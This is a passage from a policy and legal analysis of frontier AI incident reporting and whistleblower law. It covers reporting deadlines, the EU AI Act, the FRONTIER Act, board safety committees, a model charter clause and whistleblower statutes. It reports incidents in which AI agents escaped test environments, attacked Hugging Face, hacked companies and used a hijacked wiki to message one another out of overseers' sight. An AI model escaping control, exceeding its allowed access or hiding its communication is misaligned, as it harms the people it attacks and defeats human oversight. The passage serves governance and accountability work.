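A different definition could have made the shorter deadline useful. If the deadlines had run from the alert on 27 June, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 30 June, nine days before the campaign against Hugging Face began. California's 15 days would have ended on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's production systems.

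European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public found out, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In Anthropic's case, Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests.

EU law may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that it probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and its incident duties apply to providers of models already on the market. The model mainly responsible had never been released. However, KQED reports that more than one OpenAI model took part, and OpenAI would find the exemption harder to claim if any of the others was already on sale in Europe.

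This gap is serious because developers run many of their most dangerous tests before release. Küsters points out that aviation handled the same problem better by having independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

In a second, less damaging case, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months in spring 2026 and used it to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, weeks after its leaders learned of it, and later sent the Commission a report. The Commission would not say when it received the report.

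The agents on the wiki stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. Safety committees will often have to deal with a model that has plainly got out of control but hasn't yet hurt anybody. Still, the Commission seems interested in how companies fix failures. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said companies have to be "quite precise and accurate about the measures you are aiming to take".

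### Proposals to widen the reporting rules

The most relevant proposal is in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI. It recommends requiring developers to plan how to fix a failure, then following up to make sure they have fixed it. That would give a regulator the information that the safety committee has when its deadline passes.

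Kara would also require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Under rules like these, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' unauthorised internet access in May, before they attacked anyone. A regulator might receive many minor reports, but it could ask for a short notice of each near miss and a full repair plan only for the serious ones.

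The brief recommends independent investigations of the worst incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to identify which agent did what. It also suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. This could encourage developers to come forward, but indefinite protection would also reward a company that reported a failure and didn't fix it. Ending the protection if the company misses its own repair date would avoid that.

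On 10 November, the Carnegie Endowment published a longer study of SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It supports the law's basic approach of letting companies design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims. It concludes that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and should strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. One of the writers has joined Anthropic. Another now works at the emergency office that receives the reports, so the group's views may have some influence on how the state applies the law.

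The UK has no law on frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute tests models with developers' voluntary cooperation but is not a regulator. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, of controls on internal use and training, and of any power to restrict or halt deployment.

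The MPs are right to treat reporting and stopping as separate problems. They note that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The government would learn of the disagreement from a report, but the report would not settle it. The committee also recommends a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which could cover a known flaw before anyone exploits it. However, the committee cannot make law, and it acknowledges that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond the UK's legal reach.

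### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could replace the state rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

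The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the US Department of Commerce within 72 hours. It defines these incidents much more broadly than California does. Developers would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, so the escape in the example would probably qualify. OpenAI might have had to report it around 29 May, almost six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

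The bill still would not require developers to report late repairs. A report would have to give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies and state whether it involved internal use. Later regulations would set any other contents. The officials receiving the report would have no power to demand documents, so they might struggle to find out whether the developer had fixed the problem.

The bill's most important addition would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer would get a quick hearing, at which the government would have to prove its case.

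Violating an order could cost a developer $10 million a day in fines. That is half of what it would lose each day by withdrawing the popular model in the earlier example, $20 million, so the fine alone might not make it comply. The bill also makes wilful violations a crime, which would probably worry executives more.

About five of the largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously. These organisations would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Financial auditors have a similar duty under Section 10A, but they must first give the board a chance to act. A safety committee at one of these developers could share its findings with the outside organisation, which would then have to consider whether its own legal duty to refer applied. The Secretary would not have to act on a referral.

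In exchange, the bill would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois. A reasonable argument for this is that one broad federal definition would cover more incidents than three narrow state ones, and developers would follow a single set of rules.

The state laws already provide for developers to file a single federal report instead of separate state ones. California and New York can each choose to accept reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule, and Illinois must designate such a rule if the rule also requires independent audits. Congress could therefore create a federal reporting system without cancelling the state laws. Keeping them would also leave reporting rules in place if a court struck down the federal ones, since the bill does not say that the state rules would return. The bill also provides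 no money for the new Commerce Department office that would run the system.

### The draft bill attributed to Anthropic

Another federal draft would make it harder for the government to stop a model. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says Anthropic circulated it privately. By his account, the Commerce Secretary would have to approve each case personally and take it to one federal court in Washington. The government would have to explain specifically how and when the model could cause catastrophe and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would give no special weight to the government's opinion.

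An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its case again to renew it. If engineers needed 60 days to repair a failure, the government would have to prove its case twice to keep the model stopped until they finished.

The requirement that a threat be imminent would be an even bigger obstacle. The draft uses the phrase "present or impending", and Wiblin doubts that a credible 10% chance of human extinction within the next year would clearly qualify. Unremedied failures often carry risks that build up slowly. A 1 in 1,000 daily chance of a serious loss would not look imminent on any single day, even though it would add up over several months.

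The draft would also stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluations or report incidents. It also lists the states' power to halt a dangerous model for removal, but the leaked text never connects that clause to the part that overrides state law, so states would keep that power under the current wording.

Anthropic has some reason to want strong protection in court. Wiblin opposes the draft but accepts that officials hostile to the company could use a broad power to stop models as leverage for political concessions. A demanding legal test would make such abuse harder, but it would also protect a reckless competitor. If the states lost their powers too, a single cabinet official could leave a dangerous model running by declining to go to court.

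After public criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs defended the draft at length, and Dario Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part about state laws. According to Wiblin, the changes so far would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate whether models have an emergency off switch, but not order a model halted themselves. He suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases in the same Washington court, under the same standard of proof, so that stopping a model would no longer depend on the Commerce Secretary's willingness to act.

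## Reporting to a regulator without the board's consent

The committee may still think a public body should know about the failure when the board has refused to act and no law requires the company to report it. Reporting it then is the hardest step in escalation, because the committee would be giving confidential information to outsiders against the wishes of the people who run the company.

Whether the committee can report to a regulator without the board's consent depends mostly on what the company agreed before the dispute. If the charter authorises such reports, the committee acts for the company when it sends one. Otherwise, each member has to decide alone whether to speak to the regulator, at personal risk.

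### Obstacles to a report

Directors must keep board business confidential as part of their duty of loyalty. A director who tells a regulator about the escaped model after the board voted against it could face a claim for breaching that duty. Delaware companies cannot excuse disloyalty in advance. The director could argue that the report protected the company from a disaster, but it is unclear whether a Delaware court would accept this.

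The duty still allows directors to share information when the law requires it or when the board (or a committee acting within its powers) has authorised them to. They can also generally consult a personal lawyer in confidence.

Legal privilege, which protects a company's confidential communications with its lawyers, is a separate obstacle. The privilege belongs to the company, and the US Supreme Court held in 1985 that the power to waive it rests with management, normally acting through the company's officers and directors. A committee member can usually read the general counsel's memo on whether the escape broke the law, but cannot decide alone to give it to a regulator.

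The Supreme Court ruled in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that attorney-client privilege does not cover the underlying facts. Privilege therefore does not prevent the committee from reporting that the model reached the internet on 1 March and that nobody had produced the agreed proof by 31 March, even if a lawyer's memo gives the same dates. Leaving the memo out of the report protects the company. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled in 2012 that a company that voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government cannot withhold them from private plaintiffs.

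A finding may also contain trade secrets, such as the design of the test environment. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The committee therefore needs to identify a law that the company may have broken. If a large developer promised in its published safety framework to isolate dangerous tests and did not, it may have violated California law, which is probably enough for the protection to apply. The federal act does not cover disclosures to foreign officials, and it does not stop the company from suing a director for disloyalty.

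Some findings could help an attacker, such as a precise account of how the model got out through a route that engineers have not yet closed. The committee can usually describe the consequences and leave out the method, then supply technical details through a secure channel if officials ask for them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that specialist cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might be the best recipients for information in their fields. The committee needs separate advice before disclosing classified information, because giving it to an official without clearance can be a crime.

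Finally, if the charter doesn't mention outside reports, the committee cannot speak for the company unless another governing document authorizes it to. It can still ask the board for permission to make a confidential report. The request is worth making even to a hostile board, because directors who won't pay for a repair may approve a two-page notice, particularly if a lawyer explains how a refusal would look in a later lawsuit.

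A charter with no provision on reporting to regulators does not prevent members from answering a regulator who asks first. A director who receives a valid subpoena must comply even if the board objects, although the company can still claim privilege.

### Comparing the possible recipients

According to Kolt and colleagues, a government body needs four things to handle these reports well: enough security to protect sensitive information, enough technical competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. None of the obvious candidates clearly has all four.

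| Recipient | What it can do with a report | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Record it and pass it to other agencies | SB 53 gives it no power to demand documents or halt work |
| State attorneys general | Demand records, sue, and ask a court to order changes | They need a suspected breach of state law, and lawsuits are slow |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (recently renamed) | Test models and advise other agencies | It has no power to punish or stop a developer |
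| SEC | Demand records and penalise companies that mislead investors | It protects investors and cannot halt a model |
| EU AI Office | Demand information and access to models, order recalls, and impose fines | Its powers may not reach models that the developer has only tested internally |

The emergency office is the easiest to reach because SB 53 requires it to provide a reporting channel open to the public as well as developers. But the channel is for critical safety incidents, and the escape in the example probably wasn't one. A report about another kind of failure might also fall outside the law's exemption from public-records requests, so the committee should ask how the office would treat such a report before sending one.

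State attorneys general have been the most willing to act. On 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of material, including any "concerns, complaints, or recommendations" about additional safeguards for model testing. A safety committee's written finding would fit that description. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers and asked it to stop tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena three weeks later.

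The letter could not force OpenAI to stop the tests, because an attorney general has to persuade a judge to order that. The threat is still serious, because these officials enforce many laws. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, warned OpenAI about children's safety in 2025, he said his office could impose fines and even bring criminal charges, depending on the allegations (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025).

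The federal center, part of the Commerce Department, would once have been the natural choice. Kolt and colleagues named it as a key recipient in 2024, when it was the US AI Safety Institute; it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. It has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead the center to soften its findings, while others hope it will bring more money and attention.

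In October, the White House task force that oversees the Accord said AI companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, traced the demand to Anthropic's disclosure of incidents involving government systems. In one case, a model under test submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. The demand is unusual because it covers repairs as well as reports. The task force specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. A committee could cite the demand when arguing with its board, but treating it as legal protection for reporting would be unwise.

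Reporting to the SEC is useful mainly when the company has misled investors about the failure. The SEC may later take more interest in companies' own committees. In 2025, one of its advisory committees recommended requiring companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI deployments, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers on paper, but the trade secrets act would not protect a US director who reported to the Office without the company's authority. For a developer based in California, the state's attorney general is therefore usually the best first choice, provided the committee can point to a law that the company may have broken.

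### What OpenAI's agreement with California provides

OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General provides for regular contact but states no duty to report an unremedied failure.

Under paragraph 18, senior staff of OpenAI's for-profit company must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the nonprofit board's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must help set the agenda and provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". The paragraph does not mention the Safety and Security Committee, whose members know most about overdue safety fixes.

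Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in who controls the company, a change to its mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's special share rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. It does not require notice of a safety failure. Paragraph 20 lets the Attorney General hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review those four kinds of change, so the state could not use it to send an engineer to check a repair.

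The state could argue that "timely information about its operations" includes a dangerous failure that OpenAI has not fixed. OpenAI could reply that the parties would have listed safety reports if they had wanted to require them. Under paragraph 24, the San Francisco Superior Court would decide the dispute, but the state would first need to know about the failure.

The Attorney General could improve matters without amending the agreement by asking to discuss overdue safety repairs at every quarterly meeting and inviting the safety committee's chair. OpenAI might refuse, but it would have to do so openly.

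Members of OpenAI's committee also have a better argument for reporting to the state than directors elsewhere. They sit on the board of a nonprofit, and the agreement recognises that the board owes duties to the nonprofit's public beneficiaries. The Attorney General has primary responsibility for supervising charities in California, so a member who reported an unremedied failure to that office would be telling the nonprofit's own supervisor, which is easier to defend than telling an outside body.

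### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The agreement did not give California a clear view of OpenAI's failures. Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November, 130 days after the campaign against Hugging Face began on 9 July and more than five months after an OpenAI team first saw, around 26 May, that agents had reached the internet.

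The state sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company. It set out its case in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* and made two claims:

- OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that the company assured the public that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while failing to follow its own policies.
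- OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe tests, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape in the weeks before it. The state also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number comes from the company and does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks, but NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) points out that it is higher than the totals OpenAI had published or outside researchers had found.

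The state's most important allegation here is that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The company allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to end the alleged nuisance. It also seeks the profits from the alleged misconduct and up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties could reach $400,000, the cost of pausing hacking tests for two days in the earlier example. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement, or each person who saw one, as a violation. The orders about testing are likely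 to matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons for withholding some documents, such as privilege or security.

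Even so, the case shows how little a regulator can learn about a developer from outside. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October, within days of the subpoena, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). A subpoena obliges a company to produce records, but the company can continue its work while lawyers dispute which records it must produce.

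A report from an insider could have helped the state most before it wrote the subpoena. An investigator who knows that a committee recorded a finding on a particular date can request that document, and the company cannot plausibly provide a blog post instead. Nothing public shows that any OpenAI director made such a report, or that the committee had recorded a finding to send.

Reporting to a regulator gets harder once it sues the company. Bonta's office has invited anyone with relevant information to contact it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But the members of OpenAI's safety committee are directors of the company being sued, and legal ethics rules generally limit what the state's lawyers can discuss with them unless OpenAI's lawyers agree. A committee that waits for a regulator to take an interest may therefore lose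 the simplest way of talking to it.

### A model charter clause

A company can remove most of these obstacles by agreeing in advance when its committee may go to a regulator. This invented clause is for a developer based in California:

1. When the Committee records a safety failure, it shall decide by majority vote whether the failure is severe. A failure is severe if it could lead to death, serious injury, damage above $100 million, or a model operating outside the Company's control.
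2. This section applies if a severe failure remains unfixed after its deadline and the Board has refused the Committee's request for action or has not answered it within five days.
3. The Committee shall then send the Board, the chief executive and any controlling holder a final notice containing its draft report.
4. The Committee shall send the report seven days after the final notice, or one day after it if serious harm could happen sooner. It shall not send the report if a majority of its members confirm in writing that the failure is fixed or that the affected work has stopped.
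5. The report shall go to the California Attorney General, with a copy to the Office of Emergency Services. The Committee may add any other public body with authority over the failure.
6. The report shall describe the failure, the possible harm, the missed deadline, the current restrictions and the Board's response. It shall leave out legal advice, source code, model weights and instructions for exploiting the failure.
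7. The Committee may hire its own lawyers and technical experts at the Company's expense.
8. The Company authorises every report that complies with this section and shall not treat it as a breach of confidentiality.
9. From the day the Committee records a severe failure until 60 days after it closes the finding or sends a report, the Board may not remove its members from the Committee, dissolve the Committee or change this section.

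A committee could go to the state only after a deadline was missed and the board then refused or did not respond, both of which are easy to check. The failure must also be severe, so a late software update would not qualify. The damage threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53, and loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt, so the escaped model would qualify.

The committee votes on severity at the start, before anyone knows whether management will miss the deadline. A report then follows automatically unless a majority confirms that the danger is over. Unlike members of the SEC's qualified legal compliance committees, its members never face an optional vote on reporting.

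The final notice gives the board a last chance to correct mistakes in the report or stop the affected work. Stopping the work is enough to prevent the report, because the committee's main aim is to contain the danger. In the example, the deadline passes on 31 March 2027 and the committee asks the board to act that day. If the board says nothing, the final notice goes out on 5 April and the report on 12 April.

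At a daily risk of 1 in 1,000, those 12 days carry about a 1.2% chance of a serious loss. This is tolerable if an interim restriction is in force, but much less so if the work continues. The one-day option exists for cases like June 2026, when 12 days would have been too long. Even if OpenAI's committee had recorded a severe failure on the day of the 27 June alert and allowed no time for repairs, the report would not have gone out until 9 July, when the campaign against Hugging Face began.

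The clause names the Attorney General because that office can demand documents and go to court. Naming the recipient in advance also prevents an argument during a crisis about whom to report to. A developer that sells in Europe might want to add the EU AI Office. The company's authorisation would largely solve the trade secrets problem there, since the committee would have the company's permission to disclose its secrets.

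The limits on content keep privileged advice and dangerous details out of the report. Including the board's response is fair to the directors, who may have a good answer. The committee needs its own lawyers to apply the limits on content, because the company's general counsel usually reports to the chief executive, who may oppose the report.

The ban on removing members starts when the committee records the failure. If it started with the final notice, a board could replace the members the day before. A committee might keep a finding open to protect its members' seats, but shareholders could still vote those directors off the board.

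A board can rewrite an ordinary charter, so the clause belongs in the certificate of incorporation or in a contract with a controlling holder, such as OpenAI's nonprofit or Anthropic's trust. Even there, the clause would not stop Mark Zuckerberg from using his votes to remove a Meta director.

Boards are unlikely to adopt such a clause during a dispute. They might accept it beforehand to make their promises under the Accord more credible, or a regulator might insist on it. For instance, California could make it a condition of settling its lawsuit against OpenAI.

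### Objections to compulsory reporting

Legislators could go further and require every frontier developer's committee to report severe failures that the board has refused to fix. The main objection is that people would become less candid. Engineers might describe failures more vaguely, managers might keep them from the committee, and directors might set very long deadlines so that nothing is ever overdue.

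No rule could eliminate this drawback. But under a duty like the one in the model clause, a manager who admits a failure and fixes it on time does not face a report. Even a manager who misses the deadline can avoid one by stopping the affected work. Legislators could cap deadlines at, say, 90 days for severe failures, with a short interim report to the regulator if engineers need more time. They could also penalise managers who deliberately hide failures.

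A committee could also misunderstand a test result and start an expensive investigation of a harmless model. Whether such false alarms matter depends on how much good accurate reports do. In the earlier example, expected harm averages $500,000 a day while the hacking tests continue. An accurate report that ended the tests 30 days sooner would prevent about $15 million of expected harm. Subtracting the $6 million cost of pausing the tests leaves a net benefit of about $9 million. If a mistaken report cost the company $2 million, the duty would be worthwhile unless mistaken reports outnumbered accurate ones by more than about 4.5 to one.

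That calculation assumes that the regulator can get the tests stopped. If it can only file the report, false alarms still harm the company and the public gains very little. Before they make reporting compulsory, legislators should therefore give the regulator enough power to act.

Agencies may also receive more reports than they can read. If OpenAI had to report every loss of control during testing, it alone would have sent more than 80, and the federal center would struggle to investigate them all on $10 million a year. A duty that applied only after a missed deadline and a refusal by the board would produce far fewer reports. Kolt and colleagues argue for also telling governments about near misses, because officials can learn from them. Companies could send those in brief periodic summaries, which would leave investigators free to investigate unremedied failures.

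The last objection is that reports could leak. Confidential filing, an exemption from public-records requests and strict limits on what reports contain would all help. But a regulator may also publish information deliberately. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office how often it had lost control of its agents, and the state then put the figure in a public complaint. This served the public interest, but it could make the next company more reluctant to volunteer such a figure. Legislators could reduce that reluctance by barring officials from publishing technical details until the company has fixed the failure, while letting them disclose that the failure exists.

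## Legal protection for directors, staff and outside assessors who report

If the committee votes against reporting an unremedied failure, or has no power to report it, a person may decide to report it alone. Whistleblower laws can protect that person from dismissal, demotion or other retaliation.

Protection depends heavily on who reports and what they report. An engineer on a developer's safety team has reasonable protection in California. A US director or an outside assessor has much less, because most US whistleblower laws protect employees, and directors and assessors may not count as employees. The main federal laws protect reports of securities violations, so reporting a dangerous model is not enough by itself to qualify.

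### What each law covers

| Law | Who it protects | Subject of the report | Protected recipients | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Court orders, including temporary ones, and legal fees |
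| California, Labor Code section 1102.5 | Any employee | A breach of any law or regulation | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | Damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation |
| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, back pay and legal fees |
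| Sarbanes–Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and, in some cases, of their contractors | Certain kinds of fraud, or a breach of an SEC rule | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who can investigate | Reinstatement, back pay and other losses |
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the SEC, against retaliation by an employer | A securities violation | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay and legal fees |
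| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any individual | A possible securities violation | The SEC | SEC penalties for whoever obstructs the report |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders and directors, including non-executive ones | A breach of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | An internal channel, a public authority and, in some cases, the public | Compensation and temporary protection under national law |

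Most of these laws require only a reasonable belief, so a reporter who turns out to be wrong can still be protected.

### SB 53's narrow definition of an employee

SB 53 would cover a safety engineer whose job includes investigating escapes, but it might not cover a network engineer who came across the same escape by accident. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection. SB 1047, a broader California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have protected contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers.

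The network engineer could rely on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, if the company had probably broken a law. A large developer breaks SB 53 when it ignores its own published framework, so an engineer can often report a dangerous test as a violation of the law, which is usually easier to show than a catastrophic risk.

A covered employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. Shifting the burden matters because companies rarely admit to retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination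 against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for covered employees to report anonymously. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director the report accuses.

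This gives safety committee members a legal basis for seeing complaints management might prefer to withhold. But a report an engineer makes in early April might not reach them until the end of June. A committee can avoid this delay by asking to receive every report about a severe failure on the day it arrives.

The channel might have helped before the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which members of Congress say two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. If a covered employee had sent the same warning through the channel, OpenAI would have had to show it to the directors within about three months.

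### Securities laws and dangerous models

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act protects staff at the five publicly traded signatories of the Accord, but not yet at OpenAI. A dismissed employee has to show that their report contributed to the dismissal. The company then wins if it proves that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Murray v. UBS* in 2024 that the employee does not have to prove that the company meant to retaliate.

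The harder requirement to meet is that the report concern a subject the law covers. In *Nielsen v. AECOM* (2014), a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by a fire safety engineer who said his company had dismissed him for complaining that staff were marking fire safety designs as approved without proper review. The court thought the link between those designs and shareholder fraud was too weak.

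An AI engineer who reports only that "this model is dangerous" could lose for the same reason. The report is much stronger if it identifies a misleading statement to investors, such as a risk warning that describes an escape as hypothetical after one has happened.

A person who reports to the wrong recipient also loses the protection. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act does not list the press or outside AI assessors as recipients of protected reports. Two Boeing auditors told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's internal controls, and Boeing dismissed them. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled against them in 2011 because the press is not a listed recipient.

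The Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law of 2010, offers double back pay to whistleblowers who suffer retaliation and lets them go straight to a federal court. It covers private companies too, so an OpenAI employee could use it after reporting to the SEC that the company had misled investors. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a data centre company, had told only senior management about suspected violations before the company dismissed him. The SEC's rules now also require the report to be in writing and to come before the retaliation.

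### Agreements that stop people talking to the SEC

SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first enforced the rule in 2015, when the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for threatening, in a confidentiality agreement, to discipline staff who discussed internal investigations without permission. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held company, $225,000 for making departing employees give up their right to whistleblower rewards.

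The SEC rule protects any "individual", so it should cover directors and outside assessors. Under a provision that names directors, if a director contacts SEC staff first, the staff can talk to them without the consent of the company's lawyers. California's Attorney General has no equivalent rule for talking to OpenAI's directors during the state's lawsuit.

A director could also argue that suing over a report to the SEC would break the rule, since the threat of a lawsuit discourages people from reporting. The argument would not help a director who reports a purely technical failure to an AI regulator.

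### What remains for US directors and assessors

An outside director supervises the company's managers and does not normally work under anybody's direction. In *Clackamas v. Wells* (2003), the Supreme Court said that whether someone who helps run a business is its employee depends largely on how much the business controls that person. That case concerned disability law, but a court would probably take a similar approach under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, and most outside directors would not count as employees.

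The usual remedies for retaliation, back pay and reinstatement, would suit a director badly. Back pay is worth little to someone with another career, and a court can't easily order shareholders to re-elect anybody. A director is more likely to lose a committee seat, be passed over for renomination or be sued for breach of confidentiality. The most useful protection may therefore be an indemnification agreement, in which the company promises to pay a director's legal costs. Delaware courts often enforce these agreements even when the company is suing the director. Insurance is less reliable because many policies exclude such suits.

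Outside assessors are usually employed by an organisation like METR, not by the developer. The Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act protects employees of a listed company's private contractors. This might protect an assessor whose employer dismissed them for reporting a developer's fraud, although some lower courts have read the ruling narrowly. The ruling would not help an assessment organisation that lost its contract. An assessor working in New York as an individual contractor has more protection, because section 740 covers individual contractors and applies to serious dangers as well as broken laws.

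Federal law makes it a crime to retaliate against anyone, whatever their job, for giving a federal law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal crime. Retaliation includes interfering with the person's livelihood, and the maximum sentence is ten years in prison. But only prosecutors can bring a case, and an unfixed flaw in a test environment is not normally a crime.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and directors can qualify even if they are not employees. Directors who learn of a violation through the company's internal reports generally have to wait 120 days after telling the audit committee or chief legal officer before they qualify. There are exceptions, such as when a report is needed to prevent substantial financial harm to investors.

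California may be able to close part of the gap for assessors. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state enacted two laws in September to set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Once an official list of assessors exists, legislators can protect those on it without classifying them as employees.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

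EU law fills many of these gaps. The Whistleblower Directive covers non-executive directors, shareholders, self-employed people and anyone working under the direction of a contractor. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Whistleblowers can report to a public authority without telling the company first, and the European AI Office has run an anonymous channel for AI Act reports since November 2025.

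If the company dismisses or otherwise harms someone who reports a breach, a court presumes that this was retaliation unless the company proves otherwise. The person is also not liable for breaking confidentiality or revealing trade secrets if they reasonably believed this was necessary to reveal the breach. Contracts cannot remove these rights.

The report still has to concern a breach of EU law. A developer that leaves a serious risk unaddressed in a model on the European market may be breaching the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce such risks. A flaw in a prototype that has never left the company may fall outside the Act, as some of the Hugging Face attack probably did. The directive also does not cover classified information or information protected by legal privilege.

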